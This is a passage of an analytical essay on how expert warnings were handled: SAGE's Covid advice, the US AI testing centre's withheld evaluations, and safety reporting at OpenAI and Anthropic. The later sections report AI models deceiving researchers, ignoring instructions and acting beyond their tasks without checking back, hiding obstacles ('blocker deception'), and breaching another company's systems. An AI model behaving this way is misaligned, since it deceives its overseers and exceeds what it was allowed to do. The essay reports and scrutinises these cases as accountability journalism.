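- closing pubs, restaurants, gyms and hairdressers
- online teaching at universities

SAGE was highly confident that no single measure was likely to stop the epidemic growing. An accompanying paper estimated that a two-week lockdown might set the epidemic back by about 28 days, depending on how fast it was growing. In the minutes, SAGE told ministers to weigh the economic damage, which it had not assessed.

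On 22 September Johnson asked people to work from home again and ordered pubs to close at 10 p.m. He took up none of the other four measures in full. According to the inquiry's summary, reposted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), SAGE had warned that restrictions such as the "rule of six", a limit on the size of gatherings, were unlikely to be effective.

The government published the minutes on the evening of 12 October, hours after Johnson had announced a three-tier system of local restrictions. The opposition leader, Keir Starmer, called for a circuit breaker the next day. Johnson answered in Parliament that local measures offered a chance to avoid the misery of another national lockdown.

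Johnson was entitled to reject the advice. A lockdown would have closed businesses and cut people off from their families, and the benefit might have been temporary. Wales introduced a 17-day "firebreak" on 23 October. Infections fell, then rose again, and the country was back in lockdown before Christmas. The argument for a circuit breaker was that it would give the government more time, so a minister could fairly ask how it would use four more weeks.

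But the public could not hear Johnson make that argument while the advice was secret. For three weeks, people knew about the 10 p.m. closing time but not that SAGE's scientists had proposed something much stronger. Publishing the minutes at the time would have made Johnson explain his decision while a short lockdown could still have worked as planned. When the minutes were published, he had just committed to a different policy.

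Hallett accepts that ministers need not follow scientific advice, but she says they must clearly understand their reasons for rejecting it and the consequences. She found that Johnson repeatedly changed his mind during September and October. In her statement, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, she included the failure to impose a short "circuit breaker" lockdown among repeated mistakes that she called inexcusable. "Inexcusable" is a harsh word for a decision made under so much uncertainty, though the uncertainty was also a reason to decide quickly either way.

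### Four thousand deaths a day

As hospitals filled in October, Johnson changed his mind again, and on 31 October he announced a four-week lockdown for England. Vallance and Whitty appeared beside him and showed charts, including one that compared scenarios from four modelling groups. The highest curve, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, peaked at about 4,000 deaths a day in December. Deaths had reached about 1,000 a day at the peak of the first wave.

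The curve was about three weeks old, and Cambridge had since produced lower figures. Heneghan and a colleague, Daniel Howdon, compared the curve with actual deaths, a check anyone could make. The curve implied roughly 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the true average was between 200 and 300.

Vallance told MPs on 3 November that he had presented the curve as an older scenario and regretted it if this had not come across. He and Whitty said they relied more on the six-week projections. But one of those was also wrong, and the government corrected it a few days later, cutting the upper estimate of deaths in early December from 1,500 a day to 1,000.

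On 5 November the Office for Statistics Regulation, which regulates the use of official figures, criticised the government for quoting data without publishing the sources and assumptions alongside them, warning that this could confuse people and undermine confidence in the statistics. The regulator did not say that a lockdown was unjustified. Even the corrected projection allowed for as many deaths as in April, which was probably a strong enough argument for a lockdown without the older curve.

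Theresa May, Johnson's predecessor, told Parliament that to many people it looked "as if the figures are chosen to support the policy". No public evidence shows that Vallance or Whitty chose the curve for that purpose, and both had wanted stronger action weeks earlier, when Johnson did not. Slides had leaked the day before, and officials put the press conference together in a hurry, which is enough to explain the mistake. But a presenter who wants people to accept a lockdown is less likely to question an alarming chart than a reassuring one, and here the minister had no reason to question it either.

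The episode also made later warnings easier to dismiss. When deaths passed 1,000 a day in January 2021, after a more infectious variant had spread, sceptics could already cite a well-known figure that had never come true.

### "What we are asked to model"

Another dispute arose in December 2021, when the Omicron variant was spreading very fast and nobody yet knew how severe it was. Modellers advising SAGE published scenarios in which, without further restrictions, daily deaths in England would peak at 600 to 6,000. Fraser Nelson, the editor of *The Spectator*, asked Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling sub-group, why a set of scenarios from Medley's university left out the possibility that Omicron was milder than earlier variants.

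Medley replied on Twitter, "We generally model what we are asked to model." He said that policy officials discussed what they needed with the modellers, and that decision-makers were mostly interested in situations that would require a decision.

Nelson took this to mean that officials commissioned only bad news. Medley's reasoning was stronger than that suggests, because a government that might need to act before hospitals fill up has to know how bad things could get, and a mild variant would call for no action. There was also little British data on severity in mid-December. But ministers deciding whether to close businesses again also needed to know how likely it was that closures would prove unnecessary.

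Suppose a model gives 2,000 deaths a day if the variant is as severe as the last one, 1,000 if it is half as severe and 200 if it is a tenth as severe. If officials ask only for the first case, they get an accurate answer, but a minister who sees only that answer cannot know that the range extends down to 200. Someone can therefore avoid an unwelcome result by leaving the assumption that would produce it out of a study, as well as by not commissioning the study at all.

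Johnson's cabinet decided against new restrictions before Christmas. Better evidence that Omicron was milder arrived within days, and modellers at Warwick University published results for several lower levels of severity before the new year. UK deaths peaked below 300 a day. This suggests that the most important omission from the earlier scenarios was lower severity. It does not prove that those scenarios were unreasonable when the modellers ran them, since people had become more cautious and the booster programme had accelerated.

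### What the inquiry found, and who disagrees

Hallett concluded that SAGE worked well and provided high-quality advice under intense pressure, but she found weaknesses in how it chose its members, how the government commissioned its work, and how it prepared and communicated its advice. She was much more critical of the politicians. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the response of all four UK governments as often "too little, too late". Markson's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports her finding that a "toxic and chaotic" culture around Johnson made both the advice and the decisions worse.

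Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser in 2020, rejects much of this. The BBC reported his claim that the inquiry had rewritten history by playing down how wrong the experts were at the start of that year, when he says they advised against serious restrictions. Cummings has his own reputation to defend, since Hallett blamed him for much of the culture in Downing Street. But he has a point about the early weeks, because SAGE did not recommend a full lockdown in early March, and a minister who followed its advice exactly would also have acted late.

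Hallett's best-known figure also comes from a model. She concluded that locking down a week earlier in March 2020 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. That estimate depends on how much people would have changed their behaviour without an order. An earlier lockdown very probably would have saved many lives, but because it didn't happen, nobody can check the number as Heneghan and Howdon checked the Cambridge curve.

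Defenders of SAGE say that critics misunderstand its job. A closing submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argues that SAGE exists to advise, and that elected politicians are responsible for balancing health against everything else. Ministers blurred that line by saying so often that they were "following the science", which let them use the scientists' authority to justify decisions that were partly about jobs, schools and public patience. In a summary reposted by East Devon Watch, the inquiry says the impression that SAGE alone was behind the decisions may have contributed to the threats and abuse that some of its experts received.

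## The US government's unpublished evaluations of AI models

The British public learned of SAGE's advice three weeks late, but American officials have withheld the results of some government tests of AI models for much longer. The Commerce Department runs a small centre that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. In June 2026, White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations, reportedly for national security reasons. No unpublished evaluation has leaked since then, so nobody outside the government can say whether any contained a warning.

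### One centre, three names

President Joe Biden's administration created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

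The centre does much the same work under its new name. Companies let it test their models under voluntary agreements, sometimes before release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, and to compare American models with foreign ones. The centre cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding for 2026 at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan.

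### What an evaluation contains

In July 2026 the centre published a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measures what the model can do, how easily outsiders can hijack it while it works as an agent, and how often it refuses dangerous requests. It also gives scores for American models.

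| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Computer security puzzles (CTF Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

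PortBench is the centre's own unpublished test. The other three are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. Z.ai had claimed that the ability of its model, GLM-5.2, was roughly between those of two models from the American company Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.8 on the science questions but trailed it by 19 points on PortBench. On its own software test, the centre found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

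The report also combines the tests into a single scale, on which an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance.

The centre switched off the developers' outer filters to test the most that the American models could do, but tested safeguards on the versions that the public uses. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. The centre reported how often the model complied but kept its lists of dangerous questions private, so readers don't learn what to ask.

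### The 2024 report

The first known unpublished report dates from before Trump's return to office. Will Knight of *WIRED* reported in August 2025 that NIST and Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems, had run a two-day exercise at a security conference in Virginia in October 2024. Several dozen researchers red-teamed AI systems, attacking them to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data or producing misinformation. Some participants who wrote in languages such as Russian and Telugu got Meta's Llama model to explain how to join terrorist groups.

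NIST never issued the report. Knight's sources said it was one of several AI documents that NIST held back because it feared clashing with the incoming administration. If so, NIST censored itself, because Biden was still president. The fear may have been partly misplaced, since Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a similar exercise. But the plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation from the risk framework that the testers had used.

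Most of the 139 attacks are probably of little use now because the systems are long out of date. The more lasting finding, which other testers could have learned in early 2025, was that some of the framework's risk categories were too vague to apply. NIST might have had a security reason to cut the details of attacks on products still on sale, but Knight's sources gave a different reason.

### April to November 2026

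In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct the centre. The White House removed him after four days, and Chris Fall took his place. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for any lawful purpose. Burns's career was public when the department chose him, so any reasonable concern about letting a former employee of one company supervise tests of its rivals could have been raised then.

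On 5 May the department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre test new models before release. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the department deleted the announcement within a week, without explanation. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, cites a *Washington Post* report attributing the deletion to "sensitivity" at the White House, where national security aides were fighting the Commerce Department over who should test models. News outlets had already reported what the page said, so deleting it can't have kept anything secret.

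On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but the order gives Commerce no decisions to make. The agencies must share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

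A week later *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported the instruction to stop publishing. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order, but expected it to keep testing internally. The order's text does not require this pause. The classified process also covers only cyber abilities, whereas the centre tests for biological and chemical dangers too.

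On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that another company had apparently warned of a loophole in the models' restrictions. Transformer reports that the government's testing centre seems to have run its own tests days earlier, with little influence on the decision. Customers who lost access had no way to find out whether the results supported the ban or undermined it.

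Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

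The following month, two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought the move might bring it more attention and money. Nobody has produced an example of an altered evaluation.

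### What the centre still published

The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is too strong. NIST's list of publications includes assessments of three Chinese models after the June instruction, as well as new guidance on testing and handling incidents. CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 report on 17 July, nine days after completing it.

The second of the three, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out on 23 July. The American centre and its British counterpart had tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did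 not stop it from attempting attacks.

The testers acknowledged that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, and that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from a single set of 41 tasks. The warning was still timely, because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July.

In late 2024, the centre and the British institute published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since the start of 2025, however, every evaluation of a particular model on NIST's list has been of a Chinese one. The gap in published evaluations of American models therefore began well before June 2026, and the instruction may have changed less than the headlines implied.

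### The case for secrecy

A criminal could learn from a detailed evaluation which of a dozen models is best at attacking hospital software, which safeguards fail and what sort of request gets past them. A foreign intelligence service could work this out by trial and error, but many criminals could not. If the developer can fix the weakness, each week the evaluation stays unpublished before the fix helps the defenders. Officials were reportedly worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and both fears are plausible.

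Government testers may also have material that nobody else has. If the NSA tests models on unrepaired software flaws, even a description of the tasks could help another country's hackers. Published tests also become less reliable, because developers can train models on them, deliberately or not. And a company that knew the exact threshold for a "covered frontier model" could design a model to fall just below it.

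Confidentiality might lead to more testing. No law requires a company to hand over an unreleased model, and it will be more willing to do so if it knows that rivals won't be able to use the results in their marketing. Britain's budget forecasters made a similar argument for keeping their exchanges with the Treasury private.

The argument also applies to reassuring results. Suppose the government tests ten models, publishes eight harmless results and withholds two. Anyone who knows which ten it tested can infer that the other two are dangerous, as the sceptical buyer does in Milgrom's persuasion game. To hide the dangerous results, officials would have to hide the harmless ones too. Officials with an honest security policy might therefore publish nothing, so asking whether they would have withheld a reassuring report would not expose a dishonest policy.

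### Budd, Khanna and the limits of the argument

These reasons are much weaker for headline scores than for details. The GLM-5.2 report, published a month after the instruction, revealed how well Mythos Preview builds attacks with its outer filters off. The Kimi K3 assessment disclosed, days before the model was due to be available for download, that it would not refuse to help attackers. An American company can usually repair a model that runs on its own servers, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded one. That is a reasonable basis for treating the two countries' models differently, but it only justifies delaying publication until the repair is made.

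In a letter of 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted much of the security case, supporting the NSA's role and warning that adversaries could steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that open findings help other researchers and companies improve their own tests, and that the centre's public reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His proposal that the NSA and the centre work together would suit the evaluations well, because the NSA could keep its secret tests while the centre published results from public ones.

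Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, was more suspicious. In a letter to Lutnick dated 13 August, he asked for the specific justification for the leadership changes, the deleted page and the block on publication (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He wrote that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, although the department says Fall resigned from a temporary job.

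Khanna also complained that the centre no longer published findings on Chinese censorship. Under Trump's action plan, the centre was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and publish the results where appropriate. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, covered censorship, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on it. The centre may have run the tests and left out the results, or it may not have run them, which would be closer to non-commissioning. Evidence of Chinese censorship would have suited an administration that wants the world to use American models, so political suppression does not easily explain the omission. A shortage of staff or time is at least as likely.

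### The British institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) still publishes results for American models, including the kind of finding that reportedly made American officials nervous. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level security challenges and was the first to complete the 32-step network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

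AISI does not publish all its test results. When it released results for two open-weight models in July 2026, it also cited internal tests from 2025. But in the same publication, it announced that it would test Kimi K3 once the weights were available. Announcing tests in advance is useful because it makes it harder for an institute to deny later that it ran them.

AISI also has more money than the American centre, almost six times as much according to Transformer and about eight times as much according to the Associated Press, which apparently didn't count the loan. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic list several weaknesses found by AISI in the safety documents for their latest models, but none found by the American centre. The centre may have found none, or it may have reported them privately. Britain's example shows that a government can publish scores for the most capable American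 models without publishing instructions for attackers. It doesn't prove that publication is harmless, since an attacker who learned something from a British report would be unlikely to say so.

### Classification or suppression?

Under rules President Barack Obama issued in 2009, an official who classified a document had to record a reason and set a date or event for its release, and could not classify it to prevent embarrassment. An instruction to stop publishing involves none of these steps. The centre's job is to do unclassified evaluations. If the unpublished ones are unclassified, officials need some other reason to withhold them, such as a confidentiality agreement with the developer.

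Officials could make the secrecy easier to trust, with little risk to security, by publishing the June instruction and saying when it ends. The White House announced on 3 August that its testing framework was final, but released neither the document nor the measures it uses (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). If the pause was meant to last only until the government implemented the executive order, it should have ended around then. Officials could also show that each full evaluation reaches the people who have to act on it, including the developer, the operators of vulnerable hospitals and power grids, and members of Congress with a clearance. The phrase "as appropriate" in the order leaves that to their discretion.

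The administration had a motive to suppress the evaluations because it had promised light regulation, and an official finding that an American model was dangerous would have strengthened the case for stricter rules. But some officials wanted tighter control of Anthropic's models in June, and an alarming evaluation would have helped them. Another possible explanation is the fight between the Commerce Department and the national security aides. The centre may have lost its ability to speak publicly mainly because its rivals wanted to take over its work.

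Choosing between these explanations would require the evaluations, or at least the June instruction and the emails around it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records about the testing framework and received 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group. Even those documents would mostly explain how the government tests models, not necessarily what it found.

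## Safety warnings inside AI companies

Few government evaluations of American AI models have been published, so the public learns about the models' dangers mostly from the companies that build them. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the Trump administration has encouraged these companies to police themselves. Most people who write the warnings therefore work for companies that could lose money by heeding them.

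### Who warns whom

Before a company releases a model, its safety staff test what the model can do and how it behaves. Executives decide how to respond, and the company publishes a version of the results in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers whether the model deceives people while writing code, whether it respects restrictions and how well monitoring works on it. It also includes outside tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety lab.

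Companies also set thresholds in advance, so that a given test result requires a given response. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which obliged the company to add stronger safeguards. A threshold leaves executives less room to argue about a warning, but they can still argue about whether the model has crossed it. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies should honour their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people rushing towards a launch will find reasons for an exception.

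Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports on its models, and its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team has reviewed at least one. When METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, examined a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a draft of that internal review and five passages missing from the public version.

A company's board of directors can overrule its executives but depends on them for information. Since 2024, OpenAI's board has had a safety committee that can delay releases. Helen Toner, one of the directors who briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, later said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The board's new chair replied that an independent review had found the dismissal was not about product safety, which is compatible with Toner's account.

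### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed tests of alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions), including honesty.

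*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the *Journal*'s report that the model had ignored instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had expected the model to improve most at handling tasks without human help. The fault was therefore a commercial problem as well as an ethical one, since few customers want to leave a dishonest agent unsupervised.

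The company's confirmation makes it fairly certain that bad test results reached people who could stop the launch and did. It is less clear what this implies about harder cases. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new product to sell, and it published the system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It was also under close scrutiny because it had paused training of its most capable models on 20 September, after one of them gained limited internet access. A better test would be a warning about a model for which OpenAI had no substitute, at a time when a competitor was ahead.

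Outsiders also have little to check, because companies normally write system cards only for models they release. A shelved model therefore leaves no public scores to compare with its successor's. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the new models showed more "blocker deception" than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, meaning that they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had prevented them from doing their work. It also reports that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much better these results are than those of the model it rejected.

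Even if a company cancels a model's release, its own staff may still use the model. Jain said development had to be safe inside the company too. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Executives at OpenAI heeded their own staff, while Anthropic let outsiders examine its internal evidence. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. Taking no payment gives METR one less reason to flatter the companies it evaluates, but it still depends on them for access.

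METR had already criticised its host. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating research (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Among other faults, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic planned corrections, so METR published two versions of its review and recommended the original, which assessed the report as first written. Without that version, the corrections would have made the criticism look unfounded.

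The terms on which METR could publish also changed over the autumn. They appear in notes at the top of three METR documents: its summary of the evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, and its November assessment.

| METR publication | What Anthropic could do to the text | What happened |
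|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 evaluation, 1 September | Review and edit it | METR approved the final wording |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Redact any part or veto publication | No redactions, and no conclusions changed |
| Research acceleration, 5 November | Redact non-public information | Heavy redactions, which METR could disclose |

A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften criticism they expect the company to remove. Jurkovic and colleagues say that only wording, clarity and some methodology changed after Anthropic's comments, and there is no reason to doubt them. But the November terms are better, because readers learn whether the company has removed anything and whether it mattered.

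For that assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

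The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so they are unlikely to have simply found what they were looking for.

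### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A factor of two matters because Anthropic had written it into its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches a threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested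 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it made an uncertain result look settled. If, for illustration, an estimate of 1.97 has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat but still leave a serious possibility that the true figure was above the threshold. The American white paper on Iraq also turned a hedged judgement into a flat one, but the caveats it omitted would have reassured readers, whereas the most important one omitted here would have alarmed them.

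METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's criticism concerned a possible missed warning, and it did not accuse anyone of concealing a catastrophic risk.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Its securities filing in early November said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thought the company had already met it. On 10 November, five days after METR's papers came out, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on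 its observations of current models. The timing suggests outside scrutiny contributed to the change, although Anthropic had already been moving towards the same conclusion.

### The redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said its purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

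That reason covers both commercial and safety interests. A competitor who learned which training methods had worked would catch up sooner, which would cost Anthropic money and speed up the race that worries safety researchers. The safety argument is consistent with the public position of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called on 12 September for the industry to slow down. An outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered, because both would justify the same deletions.

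The redactions also removed much of what readers would need to judge the most important claims. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the faster progress. Mowshowitz says it also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. He thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR also cautioned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

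Anthropic invited METR in and allowed it to publish an alarming conclusion, so "suppression" in the usual sense poorly describes this. The company's interests were also mixed, since news that a company's models are improving twice as fast may please investors but not regulators.

But METR depended on Anthropic for its evidence. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not ask for or get the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Mowshowitz would accept the redactions in order to get the report, but wants Congress to see the full version, by subpoena if necessary. People who do not compete with Anthropic could then check it, although congressional staff have leaked secrets before and would need technical help to assess the data.

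### The resignation of David Robinson

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years at the company and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, five days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, and he called for the rigour of a nuclear power station.

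He also criticized OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment", under which the company releases models, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. In passages quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures get bigger as models become more capable. As one example, he cited OpenAI's models breaching the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

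OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices and slows down when it needs to. The shelved model supports that reply. There is also a reasonable case for iterative deployment, because real users find problems that testers miss, and it is better to find them while models are weak. The disagreement is largely about whether safeguards reduce the chance of a failure faster than more capable models increase the damage it would do. If better safeguards halve the chance of a failure at each launch, but more capable models make a failure four times as damaging, the expected damage per launch doubles.

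Robinson's job, his resignation and the breach are matters of record. His description of the culture as "broken", which he repeated to Simon (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, is his own judgement. He was well placed to make it, but in the quoted passages he does not accuse anyone of altering or burying a safety report. When Charlotte Kent described the pressure on the CDC's weekly report, she could name the article, the change and the person who had asked for it. A similarly specific account from Robinson would be much stronger evidence about the system cards.

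Bot Mutiny also mentions a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link to Robinson's departure. But even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues who see researchers lose their jobs over a leak may become more cautious.

### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, *WIRED*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate in a parting message to colleagues.

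*WIRED* also described a memo in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to these concerns. He wrote that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it should build solutions as well as raise problems because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesman said the team did rigorous work, including on where disruption might arise.

The memo and the parting message show a real dispute. The claim that OpenAI held back unfavourable findings depends on anonymous sources, and no suppressed paper has appeared to compare with what the company published. OpenAI researchers had released a well-known paper in 2023 estimating how many jobs language models could affect, so the company had not always avoided the subject. Kwon's standard could still have much the same effect as a ban, because economists can measure job losses without knowing how to prevent them, and requiring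 a solution first could delay publication for a long time.

### What the law protects

Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it. A company can easily go back on a voluntary promise, so researchers have asked for legal protection.

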